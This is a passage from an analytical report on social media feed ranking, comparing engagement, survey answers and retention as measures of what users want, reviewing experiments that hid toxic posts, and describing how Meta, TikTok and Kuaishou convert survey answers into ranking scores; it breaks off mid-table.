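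**Inertia.** People may never have got round to changing their feeds. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) compared the kinds of news sources that more than 3,000 American Facebook users said they wanted with the news pages they followed. On average, the pages were more partisan and less reliable than users wanted, and users said they had mostly come to follow them through friends' suggestions and prompts on the site. The researchers then gave some users a menu for following or unfollowing pages with one click, but no new information, and 71 per cent made at least one change. Another group received information about reliability but no menu, and made no detectable change.

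The menu brought the pages people followed closer to their stated preferences, and the changes were still there four weeks later. Inertia predicts this, since people needed only one convenient chance to change. If impulsiveness were the main cause, they would probably have drifted back. But people decide once whether to follow a page and many times a day whether to tap on a post, so inertia may explain which posts are available to a feed better than which ones people tap on.

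People may say they want serious news because it sounds good. If so, the gap between their answers and their behaviour should shrink when nobody is watching, however much time they have. To test this, Braghieri and colleagues had one group withdraw the researchers' access to their followed pages before choosing pages from the menu. When the researchers asked for access again four weeks later, they found much the same changes as among people they had been able to observe. This is good evidence that people weren't just choosing pages to impress the researchers, but less direct evidence about survey answers, which the researchers could always see.

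Agan and colleagues separately argue that users did not overstate their interest in posts by friends of another race. If they had, they should have done the same when rating suggested new friends, and Facebook's suggestions would then have looked biased too, which they didn't. This argument assumes that people feel equal pressure to look unprejudiced in both tasks.

Kim and colleagues compared people's reactions to particular posts with how much of each type of post they said they wanted. These can differ without any failure of self-control, since someone can want fewer posts from conspiracy pages and still laugh at one of them. Researchers can test whether this explains a gap by asking people about the same posts they reacted to. Agan and colleagues asked about the particular posts in people's feeds and still found a gap.

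Curiosity can make answers and behaviour differ, because people may want to see something once without wanting more of it. One of Kim's participants described liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more that they didn't want. To separate curiosity from impulsiveness, a survey would have to ask people both whether they were glad to have seen a post and whether they want more like it. A curious person would answer yes and then no, and would lose interest after a few similar posts, whereas an impulsive person would keep clicking on posts they weren't glad to have seen.

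*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in a laboratory experiment that users changed their behaviour to influence what an algorithm would show them later. A user might avoid a tempting video to keep similar ones out of the feed, so behaviour can also result from reflection.

**Good posts that people skip.** A reader can get everything they want from a friend's photograph or a weather warning without tapping on it. They may also miss a good post because it is too far down the feed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that people click on the top search results even when better ones are lower on the page, and that search engines improved once their designers corrected for this. Platforms can check for both by surveying people about posts they didn't react to and by randomly varying the order of posts. If people value the posts they skip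 even when they aren't in a hurry, engagement is missing some of the benefit, and slowing people down wouldn't help.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they call for different remedies. A convenient menu addresses inertia and a survey addresses skipped posts, but more data on clicks would address neither. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that today's algorithms are already accurate but learn preferences from biased behaviour.

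### Is the answer the truer preference?

The case for trusting people's answers is that a question gives them a chance to think. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart pantry" that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags are soon empty and orders bigger ones. But the clearest evidence of what the owner wants was their decision to buy small bags, made when they didn't have one in hand. A survey can capture that kind of judgement, whereas a record of what people eat or click mostly can't.

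The Facebook menu experiment supports this view, because people acted on their stated preferences once it was easy to do so. Four weeks later they also reported more trust in the news they saw on Facebook and more satisfaction with it.

The case against relying on people's answers is that they don't have to act on them. A person can ask for long reports on foreign policy without reading one, whereas a click takes at least a little time. Answers can also be unstable. One of Kim's participants said that people might feel liberal on some days and something else on others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, and that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

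Surveys don't guarantee reflection either. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) sets a more demanding goal. Reflective equilibrium is a philosophical term for the settled view a person reaches by adjusting their principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Someone who taps "yes" under a post and scrolls on hasn't done anything like that, and the tap may be as automatic as a like.

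Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing kinds of behaviour that need different amounts of thought. They argue that clicking is fairly automatic, while finishing an article or writing a comment may be more deliberate, so clicks would be least trustworthy for posts where these signals differ widely. But people also put effort into things they dislike. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this happens when people reply to posts on X, so effort seems to show that a post mattered to someone, but not that they were glad to see it.

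### Ranking by what people ideally want

A more direct approach is to give people what they say they ideally want and ask how they feel afterwards. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They then trained models on the answers to predict both ratings for new people.

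In the main experiment, 6,488 people said how likely they were to read or save 42 articles. The researchers then recommended each person one of ten other articles. This was either the one that models predicted the person would actually want most, the one that models predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one. Everyone had to read the recommended article. The table compares the "actual" and "ideal" groups, leaving out people who would have received the same article in either group.

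| Measure | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (7-point scale) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

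People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but felt better off for having read them. For example, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Whether the "ideal" group did better overall depends on how much enjoyment counts. The gain in feeling better off was larger than the loss of enjoyment. But people's answers about feeling better off are more likely to be influenced by a wish to look sensible than their answers about enjoyment, since they may think they ought to feel better off after reading about their savings.

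Both models in the experiment learned from what people said, so it doesn't quite compare surveys with engagement. The "actual" model predicted people's answers about what they actually wanted to read, and used no click data. The choice of articles may also have favoured the "ideal" model, because the researchers picked the ten articles partly for the large differences between people's actual and ideal ratings of them. In the training data, the "ideal" recommendations scored about 15 points higher out of 100 on ideal preference than the "actual" ones, and only about 4 points lower on actual preference. Few choices in an ordinary feed are likely to raise ideal preference so much while lowering actual preference so little. Each person also read only one article, so it is unknown whether the benefits would last over weeks of such reading.

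Other work has reordered whole feeds but measured less about how people felt. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranked posts from people's own Twitter feeds by a value each person had rated as important, and showed the result beside Twitter's ranking. In the first experiment, participants judged which feed contained more content reflecting that value. This tests whether the ranking worked as intended, but someone can recognise a value in a feed without being any happier to read it.

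### Retention and habit

Retention seems to avoid the choice between answers and clicks. It measures behaviour, so people can't inflate it just by what they say, and it reflects their experience over weeks. In the Kleinberg model, the reflective self also decides whether to open the app. Take a user with slightly better things to do, whose W is 1.2 instead of 1. The original feed in the first table would still give this user a net benefit of 2.8, but the more moreish one would give −0.8, so they would stop coming. The platform could therefore treat longer sessions among fewer visitors as a sign that its feed was holding people's attention without serving them well.

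The warning is weak because a user with a W of 1 would return to both feeds. Retention shows that the benefit is above zero, but not whether it is 1 or 7.

Habit makes return visits even weaker evidence of what people want on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model and say future work should add it. If people open an app automatically whenever they have a spare minute, the reflective self no longer controls the visit, and returning is as impulsive as scrolling. A link from a friend or a video embedded on another site can also bring people in before they have decided to visit.

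A habit may also change the alternative the user compares the feed with. In economists' models of addiction, past consumption affects how people feel when they go without. Suppose heavy use makes time away from the feed duller, so W falls from 1 to 0.8. The net benefit of the original feed then rises from 4 to 5.2, although the posts are the same and the rest of the user's life has become worse. The user would come back more reliably, which the company would record as an improvement.

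People may also stay because they don't realise how much better another feed would be. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured people's preferences, then had them make choices with the help of different algorithms. Participants made more valuable choices with an algorithm designed purely for their benefit. But for every extra dollar Schleef estimated they would gain from this algorithm, they were willing to pay only 15 cents more for it. The study used experimental tasks rather than social media feeds, but it suggests that users won't necessarily leave a worse service for a better one.

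### Which measure should count?

Answers about particular posts are probably the best starting point for judging whether a feed is good for its users, provided that people give them privately and without hurrying. Engagement is least reliable for content that people consume quickly and regret. Retention is a useful check on both answers and engagement if the company follows users for long enough, and it is more convincing when people return after a break than when they never stopped. A change that raises satisfaction and retention while reducing clicks is probably an improvement. If satisfaction rises but people gradually leave, they may have been describing a feed they admired more than one they wanted to use.

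All of this concerns the user's own welfare. Braghieri and colleagues distinguish "internalities", the costs people impose on themselves, from "externalities", the costs they impose on others. Their menu reduced internalities by bringing people's news pages closer to what they wanted. It probably reduced externalities too, because those people wanted less partisan news than they had been getting. If they had wanted more partisan news, the menu would have made their pages more partisan. A post can score well on engagement, surveys and retention even if it harms other people.

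## Do users say they like sensitive content?

Two people with inside knowledge of Facebook's data have given answers that seem to conflict. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, published *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. He wrote that as posts get closer to the limit of what the rules allow, people engage with them more on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In 2023 Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, wrote that platforms had often been disappointed to find that users had "fairly positive attitudes" towards content the platforms considered sensitive.

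If Zuckerberg is right, a platform that asked people about such posts would show fewer of them. Many would keep their place in the feed if Cunningham is right, because both survey answers and clicks would raise their scores.

The two statements are closer than they sound. Zuckerberg wrote that engagement rises near the limit even when people dislike the posts, but not that most people dislike them. The consistent complaints he described were about clickbait and misinformation, which are closer to low-quality content than to sensitive content. He also reported higher engagement for photographs with revealing clothes or suggestive poses, and for offensive posts that fall short of Facebook's definition of hate speech, but he didn't say that people disliked these. He promised a setting for users who wanted to keep seeing borderline posts, so he evidently expected some people to want them.

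Zuckerberg's remedy was to train software to detect borderline posts and show each one to fewer people the closer it came to the limit. He thought stricter rules alone wouldn't work, because people would engage most with whatever was just inside the new limit.

### How good is the insiders' evidence?

Cunningham was well placed to know. According to his *Resident Fellow* page at the Integrity Institute, he worked on content moderation and company strategy at both companies before resigning from Twitter in November 2022. The platforms also hadn't wanted the results he described, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain them.

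But he gives no figures and names no experiments in the six observations that sum up his argument. He calls the results of asking users "mixed", which implies that users sometimes did reject sensitive content, but he doesn't say how often. His informed testimony about unpublished data can't show how large the effect is or on which platforms it holds.

Zuckerberg gives no figures for his claim either, citing only "our research". He was also publicly arguing for showing people less of something they clicked on, and he justified this by appealing to what users want. Cunningham observes that platforms prefer to justify such decisions this way. That is a reason to be cautious about Zuckerberg's summary of the research, though not evidence that he misreported it.

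There is more public evidence on whether sensitive content increases engagement than on whether users like it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about their own. In a review of research on Twitter, each additional word that was both moral and emotional made a message 12 per cent more likely to be shared. Neither result shows whether readers were glad to have seen the posts.

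One public case also fits Cunningham's claim that sensitive content keeps users coming back. The blogging site Tumblr banned sexually explicit posts from 17 December 2018. It had about 521 million page views that month and 437 million the next, according to The Next Web's *Tumblr traffic dropped by nearly 100M views* (2019). The science website IFLScience reported 369.5 million for February, 29 per cent below December. Because February is shorter, average daily views fell less, by about 21 per cent.

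IFLScience also mentions a study that classed as many as 22 per cent of Tumblr's users as consumers of adult content. A site can therefore lose much of its traffic by removing something most of its users never looked for. The ban's effect is hard to isolate, because there was no comparison group and Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store shortly before the ban. A ban also drives away the people who make the posts, while ranking the posts lower in a feed may not.

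### Positive compared with what?

A positive answer about a sensitive post means little unless we know how people answer about other posts. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said it was hard to get any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Many people will agree that almost anything was "worth your time". YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding", so four of its five options are favourable.

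Suppose users rate sensitive posts 4.1 on average and other posts 4.4. A ranking based on these ratings would move sensitive posts down, even though the 4.1 alone would suggest that users like them, because ranking depends on how posts compare with one another. Milli and colleagues made a similar comparison on Twitter, between the algorithm's choices and a chronological feed, and found that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked.

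The kind of content also matters, because people may feel quite differently about the things Cunningham calls sensitive. A platform that averaged over them could get a fairly positive result because people enjoy crude jokes, even if they disliked every racist post. Zuckerberg likewise drew a general rule from several kinds of content but reported complaints about only some of them.

### The people a feed selects

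A survey can also give opposite results depending on whether it samples users or views. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, and some of its posts mock the voters of one party. 200 users enjoy these posts, 100 dislike them but can't resist arguing in the comments, and the other 700 dislike them and usually scroll past. The feed shows the posts mainly to people who are likely to engage.

| Group | Users | Like the posts? | Chance of engaging with one | Posts each person sees per week | Total views per week |
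|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 200 | Yes | 30% | 10 | 2,000 |
| Arguers | 100 | No | 30% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 700 | No | 2% | 1 | 700 |

If the platform showed one of these posts to a random sample of users and asked whether they liked it, 20 per cent would say yes. But platforms usually run item-level surveys on posts that people have already seen in their feeds. Fans account for 2,000 of the 3,700 views, so 54 per cent of the answers would be positive even though most users dislike the posts.

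The arguers fit Zuckerberg's description, since they engage and then say they disliked what they saw. Arguers and fans both have a 30 per cent chance of engaging, so the platform can't separate them with an engagement model, but it can with survey answers. If it used those answers to cut the arguers' exposure to one post a week, total views would fall by 24 per cent, from 3,700 to 2,800, and the share of positive answers would rise to 71 per cent. The fans would see as many of the posts as before.

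### Liking a post and approving of it

People can enjoy a post and still think it does harm. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get significantly different answers. Answers also change when the question is whether a post would anger other people rather than the respondent. Survey researchers have long asked about other people because respondents may not admit something about themselves.

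In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good for the world. Former employees say it chose this question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. An internal analysis found that posts with very high reach got fewer "good for the world" answers than average and more "bad for the world" answers, especially the top one or two per cent of posts by reach. The analysis doesn't show whether people who rated a post bad for the world also disliked reading it.

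Asking people about a post's effect on the world, rather than whether they like it, prompts them to consider everyone else. In the example above, suppose half of the fans admit that the mocking posts make politics worse. Only 10 per cent of users would then approve of the posts, but 54 per cent of the answers about liking them would still be positive.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

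Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested how toxic posts affect behaviour and whether people mind reading them. Their experiment covered 742 people and used a browser extension that hid toxic posts for six weeks. Most participants came through Twitter advertisements aimed at English-speaking adults in the United States in July 2022. The extension's page in the browser store described it only as something that could improve their experience by changing page content. The page didn't mention toxicity, so people were less likely to join because of their feelings about it.

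For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. It then began hiding some posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 participants, without telling them, while the other 351 kept their normal pages. A machine-learning model estimated the share of human raters who would call each text toxic. The raters' definition of toxic was a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid any text with an estimate above 0.3, usually within half a second.

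This removed 6.6 per cent of the posts and comments that the platforms would otherwise have shown, and reduced average toxicity by 73 per cent. The platforms' algorithms apparently didn't adjust, since they kept supplying the same amount of toxic material to both groups. The table gives the effect on each site as a percentage of average use during the study.

| Daily measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
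|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | No clear change | −7% |
| Browsing sessions | No clear change | −24% | −22% |
| Posts and comments the site loaded | −23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Advertisements the site loaded | −27% | −6% (uncertain) | Not measured |
| Clicks to open a post's comments | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Likes, posts and reposts | −10% (uncertain) | No clear change | +36% (uncertain, from a very low level) |

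The content and advertisement rows count everything the site loaded, including what the extension then hid, so the hiding itself can't explain the declines. The definition of toxicity describes comments that make people leave, so one would expect the opposite result.

The last two rows help distinguish interest from approval. When toxic posts disappeared, people opened far fewer comment sections, an action other users can't see. Public actions such as likes and reposts changed much less. Toxic posts seem to have attracted people's attention more than their endorsement.

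Engagement fell most among people who had seen more toxic material than the median participant before the hiding began, as one would expect if feeds show toxic posts to people who respond to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues interpret earlier exposure as a sign that people tolerate or even prefer such material, but the people in the example who argue would have had just as much exposure.

Participants with filtered pages also wrote posts and comments that were less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. Showing hostile posts to someone who enjoys them can therefore affect what other people read. Participants with filtered pages also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media, so a platform that filters its feed may lose some of its users' time to one that doesn't.

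One weakness of the design is that the comparison group had no posts hidden, so some of the fall in use may have come from losing posts that the algorithm had picked as engaging, whatever their tone. The researchers reply that when Facebook reduced posts from like-minded sources in 2020, people spent as much time on the site as before. They also found that the mix of topics in participants' feeds had barely changed. The overall result is also not very precise. Under a stricter calculation that allows for similarity between each person's days, the fall in the combined measure of engagement is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

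Participants in the filtered group showed little sign of missing the content that was removed. In a survey at the end, the two groups didn't differ significantly in well-being or in how much they valued having the extension for another month, but only 384 people answered, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A slightly larger share of the filtered group stayed to the end (91 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent of the other group), though that difference could be due to chance.

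### Clicks, payment and entertainment

The second experiment measured engagement and dislike in the same people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 4,120 American adults through Prolific, a website for research participants, and said they were hiring someone to type out the text of 100 social media posts. Each person practised on two posts, a harmless one about American football and then one that varied at random.

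Some people saw a post declaring hatred of Black people, while others saw the same sentence about "Mondays". A third group saw an insult with a strong swear word, and the rest saw a milder version, "You are very misguided." A link below each post opened three comments. Clicking it was optional and earned no money.

Participants then named the lowest payment, between $2 and $30, for which they would type out the 100 posts. The lowest bidder would get the job and be paid the second-lowest bid, so participants had no reason to ask for more or less than their true minimum. They should have asked for less money to read more toxic posts if they enjoyed them, and for more money if they disliked them.

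| Measure | Hateful post, compared with harmless version | Swearing, compared with mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the comments | 9.4 percentage points more | 2.8 points more (could be chance) |
| Payment wanted for 100 posts | $0.62 more | $0.03 more (no real difference) |
| Entertainment rating (0 to 100) | 23.9 against 35.2 | 38.9 against 33.8 |

Responses to the hateful post matched Zuckerberg's description. People clicked more, but found it less entertaining and wanted more money to read on. Responses to the post with swearing were closer to Cunningham's account, since people found it more entertaining than the mild version and asked for no extra pay. Most also recognised its tone, as 93 per cent of those who saw it and were asked said that at least one of their practice posts had been toxic. A person can call a post toxic and still enjoy it, so a platform can't use a toxicity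 score to work out what people want.

The ratings are stronger evidence than the payments. An extra $0.62 is small compared with the average of $13.61 that people in the two "hate" groups asked for. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the pilot study or the people who failed any comprehension question. Participants may also have doubted that the 100 posts would resemble the one they had practised on, which would weaken the effect.

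The experiment used only one post of each kind. The hateful post also fits the definition of hate speech that Meta used, so it is a poor stand-in for the borderline posts that a platform allows and has to rank. Its average rating of 23.9 came from a broad group of people, not from people selected by a feed because they respond to racism. People who like such material might have rated it much higher.

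### Are people better off without it?

In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, the same research group offers a theory of why a platform might show people things they dislike (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024). The theory concerns content that makes users worse off but keeps them on the site longer. For example, someone who hates seeing an abusive post may stay to read the replies and write their own. An ad-funded platform profits from the extra time, but a subscription platform would earn less because people would pay less for a worse service. The subscription result holds only if there are no network effects, meaning that users don't value the platform more because others are on it.

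In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. They filtered toxic content for some participants, both during an election campaign and outside one. Those participants scored 0.15 standard deviations worse on a combined measure of anxiety and depression symptoms, and the share of people above the usual screening threshold for moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points.

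The researchers suggest two possible reasons: people felt lonelier, and they thought less well of their own morals compared with other people's. Someone who reads abuse every day may feel decent by contrast, and lose that feeling when the abuse disappears. The result is surprising enough to need replicating, and the earlier experiment found no clear effect on well-being in its smaller survey. The result also covers only the person whose feed changed. But it is evidence against assuming that people who engage with toxic posts would always be better off without them, or that a survey about well-being would favour removing them.

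### Bad experiences among mostly welcome posts

People report many more problems when asked about a period of time than their answers about single posts would suggest. In *What on social media is bad for the world?*, 22.7 per cent of American adults said they had seen content that would mislead people, and 21 per cent said they had seen content that would increase hate, fear or anger between groups. More than one in six had seen content they thought would increase political polarisation. Respondents connected harmful content with politics more often than with any other topic.

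These figures count people, whereas item-level surveys count views of posts. Suppose each user sees 500 posts a week, and each post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one they badly wish they hadn't seen. The chance of seeing no such post that week is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. A platform could then truthfully publish either that about 39 per cent of users reported a bad experience that week or that 99.9 per cent of the posts seen were unobjectionable.

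Meta has run a survey of this kind on Facebook and Instagram, TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"). It asked people whether they had come across bullying, nudity, inflammatory posts, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Cunningham and colleagues explain that such surveys can pick up harassment that software misses, because the same words can be a joke from a friend or a threat from a former partner.

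Survey answers can also change when a product changes. In 2020 Instagram found that recent product changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. One platform at the workshop said it was possible to reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but quite difficult to improve people's general well-being.

The average answer about a post can be misleading when the post is used for bullying. If 500 classmates see a cruel joke about one teenager and 300 of them find it funny, a survey of random viewers will probably show that the post is popular. Each survey question has about a one in 500 chance of reaching the target, whose answer would count no more than anyone else's despite having far more at stake. Asking people each week whether someone has bullied them avoids this problem, but doesn't identify the post responsible.

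Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about other vulnerable users. A change that seems to affect everyone by 1 per cent may instead affect a tenth of users by 10 per cent. Most people can watch diet videos without harm, and many enjoy them, but a feed full of them could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, who may click on every one. Researchers working on YouTube's recommendations have described a change that addresses this by reducing "unhealthy" videos for the 5 per cent of people who see the most of them.

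## How is a survey answer turned into a ranking?

People answer surveys about very few of the posts they see. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and people tap fewer than 2 per cent of those questionnaires, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). To rank a whole feed by survey, a platform has to estimate the answers people would have given about the rest.

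Companies that have published their methods mostly follow the same steps. They pick views at random, ask one question about the post, and correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't. They then train a model to predict survey answers and use its predictions to change the ranking score. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how Meta did this for a feed of recommended videos on one large platform.

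### Choosing the views and the question

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they separately collected 76,263 answers on whether a video was worth the person's time and 58,872 on how well it matched their interests. They had first tested the question about returning in half-hour interviews with eight Americans, seven of whom could consistently tell it apart from the other two.

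The question appeared at random, immediately after a video, whether the person had watched, liked or skipped it. Kuaishou waits to ask until someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. By then people have seen enough to judge the video, but the survey misses most of the videos they rejected at once. The answers will therefore make the feed look better than it is and give a model trained on them little information about the worst recommendations.

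The wording of the question also matters, because answers to an undemanding question such as "worth your time" bunch at the top of the scale. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers "uncertain" as a third answer, so that people with no clear view don't have to guess.

Companies also choose questions by trial and error. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had tried different wordings to find one whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. The researchers point out that a company could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial ranking change. A question chosen this way partly reflects the company's existing view of the posts.

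### Correcting for who answers

Suppose a platform shows a survey about one video to 1,000 people. Of these, 200 like giving their opinion and answer half the time, and 80 per cent of them enjoyed the video. The other 800 answer one time in 20, and only half of them enjoyed it. The platform gets 140 answers, of which 100, or 71 per cent, are positive, although only 56 per cent of the 1,000 people enjoyed the video.

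The usual correction is to weight each answer by the inverse of the chance of getting it. An answer from the keen group counts twice and one from the reluctant group counts 20 times. The positive answers then add up to 560 out of 1,000, which is correct.

The platform has to estimate these chances. TikTok trains a second model to predict whether a person will answer (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024, *USM*). One of the model's most important inputs is how often the person has answered before. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated the chance from age, region, activity and time on the platform.

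Yu and colleagues measured the correction's benefit by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5. For TikTok's satisfaction survey, the correction raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to answer. But the researchers could only check the model against answers they had received, so nobody knows how well it works for people who never answer.

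The correction also magnifies mistakes, because a careless tap from a reluctant person counts 20 times. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier Kuaishou system, reduces this problem by setting a minimum for the estimated chance of an answer. The minimum makes the results steadier but restores some of the original bias. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people probably answer at random, and leave that problem to future work.

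### Predicting the missing answers

Meta's survey prediction model for the return question is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

P(positive answer) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is a fact or prediction about the user and the video, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. Training finds the weights that make the probabilities fit the answers people gave, with a penalty for large weights so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. Bakhshi and colleagues counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative. They dropped the neutral answers, which had made the model less accurate.

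For example, suppose b is −0.5 and the model has only two inputs: the chance that the user finishes the video, with a weight of 2, and the chance that they press "not interested", with a weight of −10. If those chances are 0.80 and 0.01, z is 1.0 and the predicted chance of a positive answer is 73 per cent. If the chance of "not interested" were 0.15 instead, z would be −0.4 and the prediction would fall to 40 per cent.

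Many of the real inputs are also predictions of engagement. Others include the video's topic, the user's past behaviour and signs of negative feedback. Meta built a similar model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, by adding a small layer on top of the main ranking model's existing predictions. This takes little extra computation and makes good use of a few survey answers, but it limits what the survey can add. If two people behave the same way towards similar videos and only one is glad to have seen them, a model that relies on behaviour will give both the same score.

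Bakhshi and colleagues found that people's survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal, and took this as evidence that the survey adds new information. Li and colleagues applied almost the opposite test to Kuaishou's survey question. They found that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual and dissatisfied viewers less, and took this as evidence that the answers were valid. Both tests are reasonable, but they are in tension. An answer that differs more from behaviour adds more information but is also harder to predict from behaviour.

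Published accuracy figures are modest. Meta asks Reels users "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and reduces the five answers to two. Its model classified 71.5 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 59.5 per cent for the simple rules it replaced. When the model predicted a match, it was right 63.2 per cent of the time, up from 48.3 per cent, and it identified about two thirds of the actual matches.

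One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it had done better in some cases. At 0.2, the predictions account for 4 per cent of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the posts in the top half by prediction would also be in the top half by actual answer, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

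Weak predictions become more useful when a platform has thousands of posts to choose from. On the same assumption, the top 1 per cent of posts by prediction would get real answers about half a standard deviation above average. Some of the error comes from random taps in the survey answers, which no model can predict. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects (cats versus politics, for example) or users than for others. They thought they might need extra surveys to fill the gaps.

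### Changing the score

TikTok multiplies each survey prediction by a weight and adds it to the rest of the score, as in the worked example at the start of this report. Meta's system for the return question changes the score only when the prediction is fairly high or fairly low. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, the rules are:

- If p is above 0.76, add α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
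- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

Engineers tune α, which is positive, and β, which is between 0 and 1. The last column below uses made-up values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β.

| Predicted chance of a positive answer | Adjustment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +α | +0.05 |
| 0.50 | None | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.18β | −0.09 |

Every video above the upper threshold gets the same boost, so a video predicted at 0.99 gets no more than one predicted at 0.77. The penalty starts near zero and grows as the prediction falls.

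Meta set the upper threshold so that 80 per cent of the predictions above it would be right, and the lower threshold so that 60 per cent of those below it would be. The person would therefore have wanted more of about two in five of the videos that lose points. The penalty is gradual, so the videos closest to the lower threshold lose very little.

Kuaishou's newer system, EASQ, has no separate survey term. Its ranking model learns from so many clicks and watch times that a few answers would hardly affect it, so Li and colleagues gave the answers a small network of their own, which behavioural data can't overwrite. They then train the main model on pairs of videos, one that got the answer "satisfied" and one that got "dissatisfied". The method, direct preference optimisation, comes from the training of language models. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

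−log σ(0.1 × (main gap − survey gap))

Here σ is the same function that turned z into a probability above. The "main gap" is the logarithm of the main model's score for the satisfying video minus the logarithm of its score for the other one, and the "survey gap" is the same difference in the survey network. The quantity gets smaller as the main gap grows. Kuaishou then ranks videos by the main model alone, which by then has learned some of what people said in the survey.

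### Does the answer predict whether people come back?

Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether a person's survey answer helped predict their return the next day. They counted a return only if the person watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos, which excluded people who had opened the app by accident. The basic model already used each person's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, details of the video, and the person's reaction to it. The table shows how adding one survey answer changed the model's performance.

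| Answer added | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more like this | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches my interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the return question made a statistically significant difference. Among people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

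The return question has an advantage because answering it is close to predicting what the researchers were measuring. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say "very likely" after almost any video. The 28 days of history should account for much of that habit in regular users. But the model has little history for newer or occasional users, so their answers may reflect their opinion of the app rather than the video. Asking the same person about several videos would help separate the two.

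The improvement also came from people's actual survey answers, which Meta has for only a tiny share of views. The ranking uses predicted answers, so its effect on return visits needed a separate test.

### What happened in live feeds

All three systems went through an A/B test, in which some users get the new ranking and others keep the old one.

| | Return question (Meta) | Interest question (Facebook Reels) | Satisfaction question (EASQ, Kuaishou) |
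|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 14 days | More than 10 million users | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic, two settings |
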